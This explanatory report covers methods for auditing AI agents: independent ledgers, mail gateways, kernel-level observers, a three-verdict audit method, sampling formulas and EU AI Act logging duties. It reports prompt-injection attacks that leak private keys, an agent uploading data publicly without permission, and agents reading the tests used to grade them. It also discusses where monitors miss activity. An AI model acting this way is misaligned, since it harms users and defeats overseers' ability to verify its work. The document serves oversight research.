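This source also has gaps. For cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies as a continuous stream, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls, though all of those matched. The provider also has no record of the programs that ran on the operator's machine. An auditor has to request the copies while they still exist, and needs a provider with no stake in the result. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI both ran the agents and provided the model, so its stored calls wouldn't have been an independent record.

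An outside anchor for the ledger would expose later rewriting, but not a ledger that the operator had falsified from the start.

Keeping a ledger takes little time but a fair amount of space. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The researchers' ledger was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept every version. Keeping only one copy of the record would reduce the ledger to its minimum size, 1.08 times that of the records.

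The ledger is also a second copy of everything the model received, including any customer data. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting an independent record to the fields an auditor needs to check the claim, and restricting who can access it and how long it is stored. This works better for a narrow claim about outgoing email than for a word-for-word comparison, which needs the full text.

### Gateways

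*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging code built into an agent's software from interception at its boundaries. A *gateway* is a boundary that every action of one type has to cross, such as the server that delivers all of a company's outgoing mail.

In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a firm supplies an agent log with valid signatures and an intact hash chain. The log shows three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor could determine the cause only if the gateway also recorded which program sent each message.

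The gateway in this case computes each attachment's fingerprint itself, because a fingerprint copied from the agent's request would only repeat what the agent reported.

A gateway is cheaper than a full ledger and easier to put under someone else's control, but it records only the actions that pass through it. A mail gateway would not record an upload of invoices to a website, so the billing company would need a gateway for all network traffic and would have to block every other route.

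### Operating-system observers

A transcript has one entry for each tool call, even if the call starts a script that does a hundred things. Any program must make a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. An observer that records system calls can therefore track both the agent's actions and those of any script it starts.

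In an example from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), an attacker adds a script to the instructions an agent uses for checking citations. The agent's transcript contains one command, `scripts/sync_cache.sh`, which finishes without an error. The system calls show a program opening the user's private key and then connecting to an outside server.

An agent can also cause such a leak without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The agent already had the right data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public website without permission, just to get a web address it could cite.

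The researchers tested fixed rules on attacks of this kind, such as "never read a private key" and "never contact a server that isn't on the list". The agent carried out the malicious instructions in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of the 18. The rules raised no alarms in the other seven runs, or in 25 runs without an attack. All four misses involved the same attack, which added a hostile address to the project's version control settings. The change was inside the agent's permitted folder and involved no network traffic, so it broke no rule, even though the system calls contained evidence of it.

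Bühler and colleagues also used the observer to examine runs that had produced correct results. Two of the researchers inspected the files, commands and servers involved in 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations. In six of these, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had read the tests used to grade it. The study compared the observer with tests of the output, so it doesn't show how much of this activity a careful reader would have found in the transcripts.

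System calls reveal little about purpose. An agent that reads a customer's invoice to repair a program makes the same call as one that reads it to steal data. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer that tries to connect system calls to their purpose. It captures the messages between agent and model after decryption, and records system calls through a Linux facility called eBPF. It then links each model reply to later actions by tracing which program started which, looking for events within a fraction of a second of the reply, and matching file names or commands that appear in both.

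In a test of AgentSight, a web page contained hidden instructions that made an agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a language model identified the attack from those 37. This was a single demonstration, with no false-alarm rate. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%, based on three runs of each. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from their observer, but they had only ten runs per condition and acknowledge that they could have detected only large effects.

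What a monitor misses depends partly on where it records activity. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepted shell commands but missed the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't use the shell. The study added the agent's own event stream to cover those tools. That stream comes from the harness, so it isn't independent, but the study also fingerprinted the files before and after each run. Comparing the fingerprints reveals any changed file, regardless of what the event stream contains, but not a file that the agent only read.

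An observer in the kernel is harder to avoid than one in the shell, but an agent or operator with administrator rights could still switch it off or edit its log. The observer should therefore send each log entry off the machine immediately.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a statement of exactly which code they loaded there. Checking this signed statement from outside is called *remote attestation*. If a company ran the logging proxy this way, an auditor would have evidence that the operator hadn't modified it. The auditor would then have to trust the processor's maker, and would still need to know that all the agent's traffic went through the proxy.

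Attesting the harness would help less. SWE-agent lost tool calls while running exactly as its developers released it. An attestation would have confirmed that the code was genuine, but the transcript would still have been missing those calls.

### PeerReview and Accountable Virtual Machines

Checking one party's record against another's predates language-model agents. Dai and colleagues built on two systems by Andreas Haeberlen and others. In one of them, *PeerReview* (2007), each computer in a network keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. The sender and receiver both log each message, so if one omits it, the other's log can reveal the omission. An auditor can check an agent's log in the same way against the logging proxy's record or the model provider's copy.

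PeerReview also checks a computer's behavior by having other computers feed its logged messages into a trusted copy of its software and see whether the copy produces the same replies. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010) extends this to whole programs by recording everything that enters a virtual machine, so that an auditor can replay the run.

Replay works only if the same inputs always give the same result, and a language model may answer the same request differently each time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes repeating only the predictable parts, such as the decision whether a policy allowed an action, because fully replaying a model's reasoning may be impractical. An auditor could similarly feed a harness the model's recorded replies and compare the tool calls and transcript it produces with the originals. This could expose a harness that someone had modified to write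 false entries, but not SWE-agent's omissions, which the unmodified software would repeat. The replies would also have to come from the proxy or the provider, because any reply missing from the harness's own log would be missing from the replay too.

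## Designing an audit from claim to verdict

A vague claim can keep an auditor from reaching a verdict even when the records are good. Suppose a firm tells customers that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The statement leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and whether one approval can cover several emails. An auditor who settles these questions after reading the logs may, without meaning to, choose answers that fit the logs.

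Zhao therefore wants the auditor and the firm to agree on the terms before anyone reads a record. A claim is *auditable* when it specifies four things, shown here for the emails the agent sent in March 2026:

| Element | The email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that goes outside the firm must fall within a grant. The grant must contain the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before sending. |
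| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | What the records must contain for each verdict |

A *grant* is a permission, and the *authorization server* is the software that issues it. The auditor must also be able to get each record from its writer.

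The rewritten claim covers less than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into an email's body without violating P-7. It also lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient in one step. Zhao advises firms to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim, which would let customers see these limits. A claim like "our agent is safe" fails at the first element because it contains no policy to check.

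### Three possible verdicts

For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao defines three verdicts:

- *Contradicted* means the records establish that at least one action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported* means there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of them complied.
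- *Undecidable* covers everything else. The auditor then reports which record was missing.

One unapproved email is enough to contradict the March claim, but approved emails, however many, support it only if the auditor also knows that there were no others. The agent's own log can't prove that there were no others.

An undecidable verdict leaves open whether the firm committed a violation. A customer's contract could count such a verdict against the firm, which would give the firm a reason to look after its logs. The auditor should still report the verdict as undecidable, since a missing record doesn't prove a violation.

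### The March emails

Zhao's teaching case has five states, A to E, each with different evidence. In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The firm should probably tighten that setting. But the configuration doesn't record emails, so the March claim is undecidable.

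In the other four states, the auditor compares the three logs:

| State and email | Agent's log | Grant log | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: `tx-19` | refers to grant `g-5531` | a person approved that grant for the same recipient and hash | delivery to that recipient, with the same hash | complies |
| C: `tx-23` | a confirmation in the chat interface, no grant | complete, with no matching grant | delivery to an outside address, with the same hash | violates P-7 |
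| D: `tx-31` | no grant and no identifier to match it with other logs | lost for that hour | no sign of a grant | undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | no entry | no matching grant | delivery from the agent's account | undecidable |

The times for `tx-19` are in the right order. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The three records were written separately and are consistent, but they cover only this one email.

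Email `tx-23` alone contradicts the whole March claim if the grant log is complete for the entire period in which someone could have approved the email. P-7 allows batch approvals in advance, so a complete log for the time just before the email is not enough. The firm lost an hour of the grant log in a storage migration, and if that hour came before `tx-23`, it could have contained a batch grant that covered the email. An auditor would have to rule this out before treating the lack of a recorded grant as evidence that nobody approved the email.

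The same lost hour makes `tx-31` undecidable. The grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao treats the loss as a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping, so a firm that loses a log doesn't escape criticism.

State E is the mismatch between the agent's signed log, which lists three emails, and the gateway's log, which lists four. The fourth email has no grant, but P-7 applies only to emails that the agent sent. Whether it is a second violation therefore stays undecidable until the auditor has another record of who sent it.

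If the firm produced a valid grant for `tx-23`, the March claim would become undecidable. The auditor would still need to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant before finding the claim supported.

### Why a confirmation is not a grant

The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation of `tx-23` under a user's account. The firm might cite that entry to argue that a person approved `tx-23`, but it is the audited party's own record of the approval. The authorization server, by contrast, is outside the agent's control.

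The two records can also cover different things. A user might click "confirm" under the words "Send the summary to the client?" without seeing the address or the file. P-7 requires a grant that contains the recipient and the hash of the attachment. If the agent later swaps the file or changes the address, a program can detect that the email no longer matches the grant. The firm could also have the gateway check the grant first and refuse to deliver an email without one, which would prevent the violation instead of recording it.

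Zhao proves that the agent's confirmation isn't enough to show that a person approved an email, using the same argument that ruled out a company's own log as proof of compliance. If no independent record shows that a person approved the email with its exact recipient and attachment, the records could be identical even if nobody had approved it, so a sound rule can't return "supported".

Grants don't have to slow the work down. Zhao prefers one approval for a defined batch of emails, which an auditor can still check, because people asked to approve every email may start clicking automatically. Neither a grant nor a confirmation shows what the person understood or intended.

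### Links to earlier auditing methods

The method extends *Auditable Agents*, an earlier framework for judging a single action. In that framework, a complete audit verdict has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Part | Question | A gap that would leave it unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What happened? | The log shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom. |
| c, the context | In what circumstances? | The log omits an earlier version of the email that a policy check blocked. |
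| ν, compliance | Did the action follow the policy? | The policy requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals. |
| r, responsibility | Who caused it? | The log shows which agent sent the email but not which agent delegated the task. |
| σ, integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit it. |

*Auditable Agents* also proves that compliance with a policy is undecidable if the policy depends on a field that the relevant log entries never contain, however many events the log holds. A firm should therefore write its policies before it designs its logs. The framework includes an *Auditability Card*, a short form on which developers declare which records their system keeps.

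In the framework's tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to omit these checks. The framework grades a log's integrity on four levels, with signed logs at the top. The signed log in state E would earn the top grade despite the missing email, so Zhao treats completeness as a separate condition.

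Zhao takes the order of work from two standards for professional auditors. Under ISAE 3000, which covers assurance work other than audits of past financial statements, an auditor checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. Zhao's distinction between occurrence and completeness comes from ISA 315, a standard for financial audits. Zhao borrows only this structure, so "supported" isn't a professional assurance opinion. The method also leaves out auditor independence, how large an error has to be to matter, and sampling.

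### How many runs to sample

A program can compare every email in March with the grant log. Someone has to read the runs to answer other questions, such as whether the agent claimed checks it never made, and a firm with thousands of runs can't pay someone to read them all.

One faulty run in a sample is enough to contradict a claim about every run, but a sample can't support such a claim. It can support a claim about a rate, such as "fewer than 1% of the runs in March contain a false claim of testing", with some risk of error. The auditor should decide beforehand how many runs to sample and what risk of error is acceptable, as part of the decision rule.

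Suppose a share p of all runs is faulty, and a reviewer notices a fault in a faulty run with probability d, the hit rate. A randomly chosen run then produces a find with probability pd, and no find with probability 1 − pd. The chance of at least one find in n runs is:

P = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

To reach a 95% chance, the auditor needs n to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd), where ln is the natural logarithm:

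| Share of runs with a fault | Hit rate 50% | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 119 runs | 66 runs | 59 runs |
| 1% | 598 runs | 332 runs | 299 runs |
| 0.1% | 5,990 runs | 3,328 runs | 2,995 runs |

The auditor needs approximately 3/(pd) runs, where p is the fault rate and d is the hit rate. Halving either rate therefore doubles the number of runs. With the 37% hit rate of the volunteers who looked for altered records, the auditor would need about 810 runs at a fault rate of 1%.

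The human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* took 8 to 12 minutes per run. At that pace, 598 runs take 80 to 120 hours, and 332 runs take 44 to 66 hours. Training reviewers or giving them better links to the evidence could reduce the sample enough to make up for the time it takes.

If a reviewer who catches half of the faulty runs they read finds none in 598 runs, the auditor can say that a fault rate of 1% or more would have led the reviewer to find at least one at least 95% of the time. The sample may still contain faults. At a rate of 1%, about six of the 598 runs would be faulty, and the reviewer would notice about three.

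False alarms add work that the formula leaves out. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 10% would also flag about 59 of the 592 sound runs. The auditor has to check every flag against other evidence before counting it as a find.

### Measuring the hit rate with seeded errors

The auditor needs a figure for the hit rate, d, and guessing it is risky. If the auditor assumes d is 90% and reads 332 runs, but the true figure is 50%, the chance of finding at least one fault when 1% of runs are faulty is only 81%.

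*Seeded errors* are faults that the auditor plants to see how many the reviewers catch. The auditor can measure d in these steps:

1. Copy some records that other evidence has shown to be sound, and put one known fault in each copy.
2. Mix the copies with the ordinary sample without telling the reviewers which they are.
3. Divide the number of seeded faults that the reviewers catch by the number planted.
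4. Remove the seeded copies before calculating any result about the firm.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch faults. If they catch 18 of 20 seeded faults, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A cautious auditor would plan with 68%, which raises the required sample from 332 runs to about 440.

Seeded faults can also help estimate how many real faults the reviewers missed. If they caught 10 of 20 seeded faults and confirmed four real ones, the sample probably contains about eight real faults, including about four they missed.

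Both estimates depend on the planted faults being about as hard to notice as real ones, so the auditor should screen them for telltale traces, as Dai and colleagues did. A broken hash chain would be one such trace, so the auditor should check the original records' hashes separately and give reviewers copies without hashes. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, in which case the measured rate applies only to audits where reviewers expect a test.

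Researchers could also use planted faults to test Zhao's whole method, which nobody had done when Zhao proposed it. They would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete fields, entries or the independent record and sign the shortened log again. They would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false findings of contradiction, and time each check.

### What the sampling formula assumes

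The formula requires the auditor to choose runs at random from all the runs the claim covers. If the firm picks the runs, or the auditor reads only the suspicious ones, the result doesn't apply to the rest. Reading risky runs first is still sensible, but the auditor should report them separately from the random sample. A run that left no record can't be in the sample, so the auditor first needs an independent count of runs, for example from the model provider's bills.

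The formula also treats each reading as an independent chance to notice a fault, but reviewers have blind spots. Suppose a reviewer with a 50% hit rate always recognizes half of the fault types and never the other half. If all the firm's faults are of one type, the chance of a find can't rise above about 50%, however many runs the reviewer reads. Two models showed such a pattern when judging altered network dossiers, accepting every defect in all three readings. Seeding several types of fault and reporting a hit rate for each would reveal these blind spots.

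Some faults leave no trace in the record. If the harness doesn't log uploads, d is zero for an upload, and the auditor needs a better record because a larger sample won't help detect it.

### Matching the evidence to the question

The wording of a claim determines which evidence an auditor needs. In the billing run, an auditor can check the claim "all 212 tests pass on the delivered code" by running the tests again, which requires only the code and the tests. Checking the claim "the agent ran all 212 tests before it reported" requires a record of the run.

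The table gives the least evidence that could answer some common questions. The cost and privacy entries are rough judgments:

| Question | Least evidence | Cost | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result work? | The output, with tests or a specification that cover the whole requirement | Low if such tests exist | Low: only the delivered work |
| Did the agent run the tests it reported? | The command and its result in the transcript, with the version of the files | Low with a stored link | Medium: results can contain customer data |
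| Did the agent rely on a shortcut or an unstated assumption? | The full transcript and a reader who knows the subject | High: over an hour for a long run | High: everything the agent read |
| Is the deployed agent the one the firm documented? | Identifiers for the model, tool definitions and control settings in the run's record | Low: a program compares them | Low: no content |
| Has anyone changed the log since a certain date? | A hash chain or Merkle tree, with an anchor from that date | Very low | Low: the anchor's holder receives only a hash |
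| Did the agent log every external email? | The log of a gateway that every such email must cross | Medium: another team runs it | Medium: senders, recipients and times |
| Did a person approve every external email? | The gateway's log and a complete grant log | Medium | Medium: also the names of approvers |
| Did customer data stay inside the firm? | Independent proof that the agent had no network access, or a record of all outgoing traffic | Low if the firm blocks access, otherwise high | Low if the firm blocks access, otherwise high |
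| Did the harness omit or invent entries? | A second record of the model's messages and the programs that ran | Medium: little delay but much storage | Very high: a second copy of what the model received |
| What did the approver understand? | None of these records can answer this | | |

The second and third questions rely on the transcript, which may be enough for a developer reviewing a code change but not for an auditor in a dispute with the company that runs the harness.

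Rules based on fields can't check compliance with every policy. Zhao's example is a policy that an agent "discloses no identifying information". A gateway can record that an email left the firm, but someone has to read the email to judge whether a description in it identifies a customer. The auditor could use a program to confirm that the gateway's log is complete, then give reviewers a random sample of the emails.

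### The EU AI Act's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. One that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that repairs a billing program probably wouldn't.

Four of the act's articles bear most directly on audits:

- **Article 12** requires systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. Only certain biometric systems have a list of minimum contents, which includes the times of each use and the people who verified the results.
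- **Article 14** covers human oversight. In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to its purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024).
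- **Article 26** applies to deployers, the organizations that use a system. They also have to keep logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that deployers must also cooperate with the authorities.

Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, anchors or a second writer. A firm could have the capabilities the article describes and still be unable to explain the fourth email in state E.

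These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Those dates had not changed as of early October 2026.

Some documents still give the old date. The March 2026 version of Sharif's draft log format states that the act applies in full from 2 August 2026. It also describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognized standards, but Article 12(2) contains only the three purposes. A firm that plans its logging from such a draft should check it against the law.

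These rules apply to systems on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An auditor in 2028 could therefore find that only one of two similar agents has to keep logs.

The regulation also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, new powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to give access to a system and retain data and documents, and it can appoint independent auditors. A company that answers its requests with incorrect or misleading information can be fined. These powers could help an investigator more than Article 12 does, because the AI Office can demand specific evidence.

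### Unfinished technical standards

Three documents may eventually fill in the technical detail. None was final in early October 2026.

**ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and a model for organizing the information, to be used with a risk management system. It has been at the final-draft stage since the summer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists a publication date of June 2027 for the European edition, less than six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

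**prEN 18229-1** is a European draft written with the AI Act in mind. The May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and privacy. It builds on ISO/IEC 24970, and an annex relates its contents to the act. Smith (2026), a standards specialist, says the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. The public enquiry closed on 27 July, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and Zhao found the draft still awaiting approval at the end of September.

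**AIMS** (AI Identity Management System) is a draft from an IETF working group. It follows the earlier *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), which proposed using existing internet standards for agents' identities and permissions instead of inventing new ones. Adoption by a working group gives AIMS more standing than an individual's draft like Sharif's, but it creates no legal duty.

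AIMS supports the distinction at the center of the email case by specifying that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It also requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that the seven minimum log fields in AIMS include the requested action and not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show whether an email matched its grant. AIMS also leaves each firm to write its own policies and criteria for compliance.

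Zhao wants future standards to tie each approval to the exact action it covers, which would help with `tx-23`. Zhao also wants them to require a second writer for every type of consequential action, which would give more firms the kind of gateway log that showed the fourth email.

### Privacy and retention

More evidence makes an audit easier but exposes more personal data. *Auditable Agents* treats privacy as a limit on how a firm may collect, keep and edit evidence, so an audit has to work within that limit.

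The decision rule shows which fields the auditor needs. For the auditor to check P-7, the gateway has to store the time, the sending program, the recipient and the attachment's hash. It doesn't need to store the email's text or the attachment itself. If the firm later wants to check whether emails identified customers, it will need the text, which it can restrict to the few people who read the sample.

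A firm can also keep different records for different lengths of time. It might delete full transcripts after a few months but keep the much smaller gateway and grant logs for longer, if data protection law allows. When a dispute begins, it should stop deleting any records related to the disputed runs.

The six-month minimum may be too short for some audits. If the email agent were a high-risk system and the firm kept its logs for exactly six months, the records of `tx-19` and `tx-23` would be gone by early September. An audit that started in October would have to return "undecidable" for both emails, even though the firm had met its legal duty to keep the logs.
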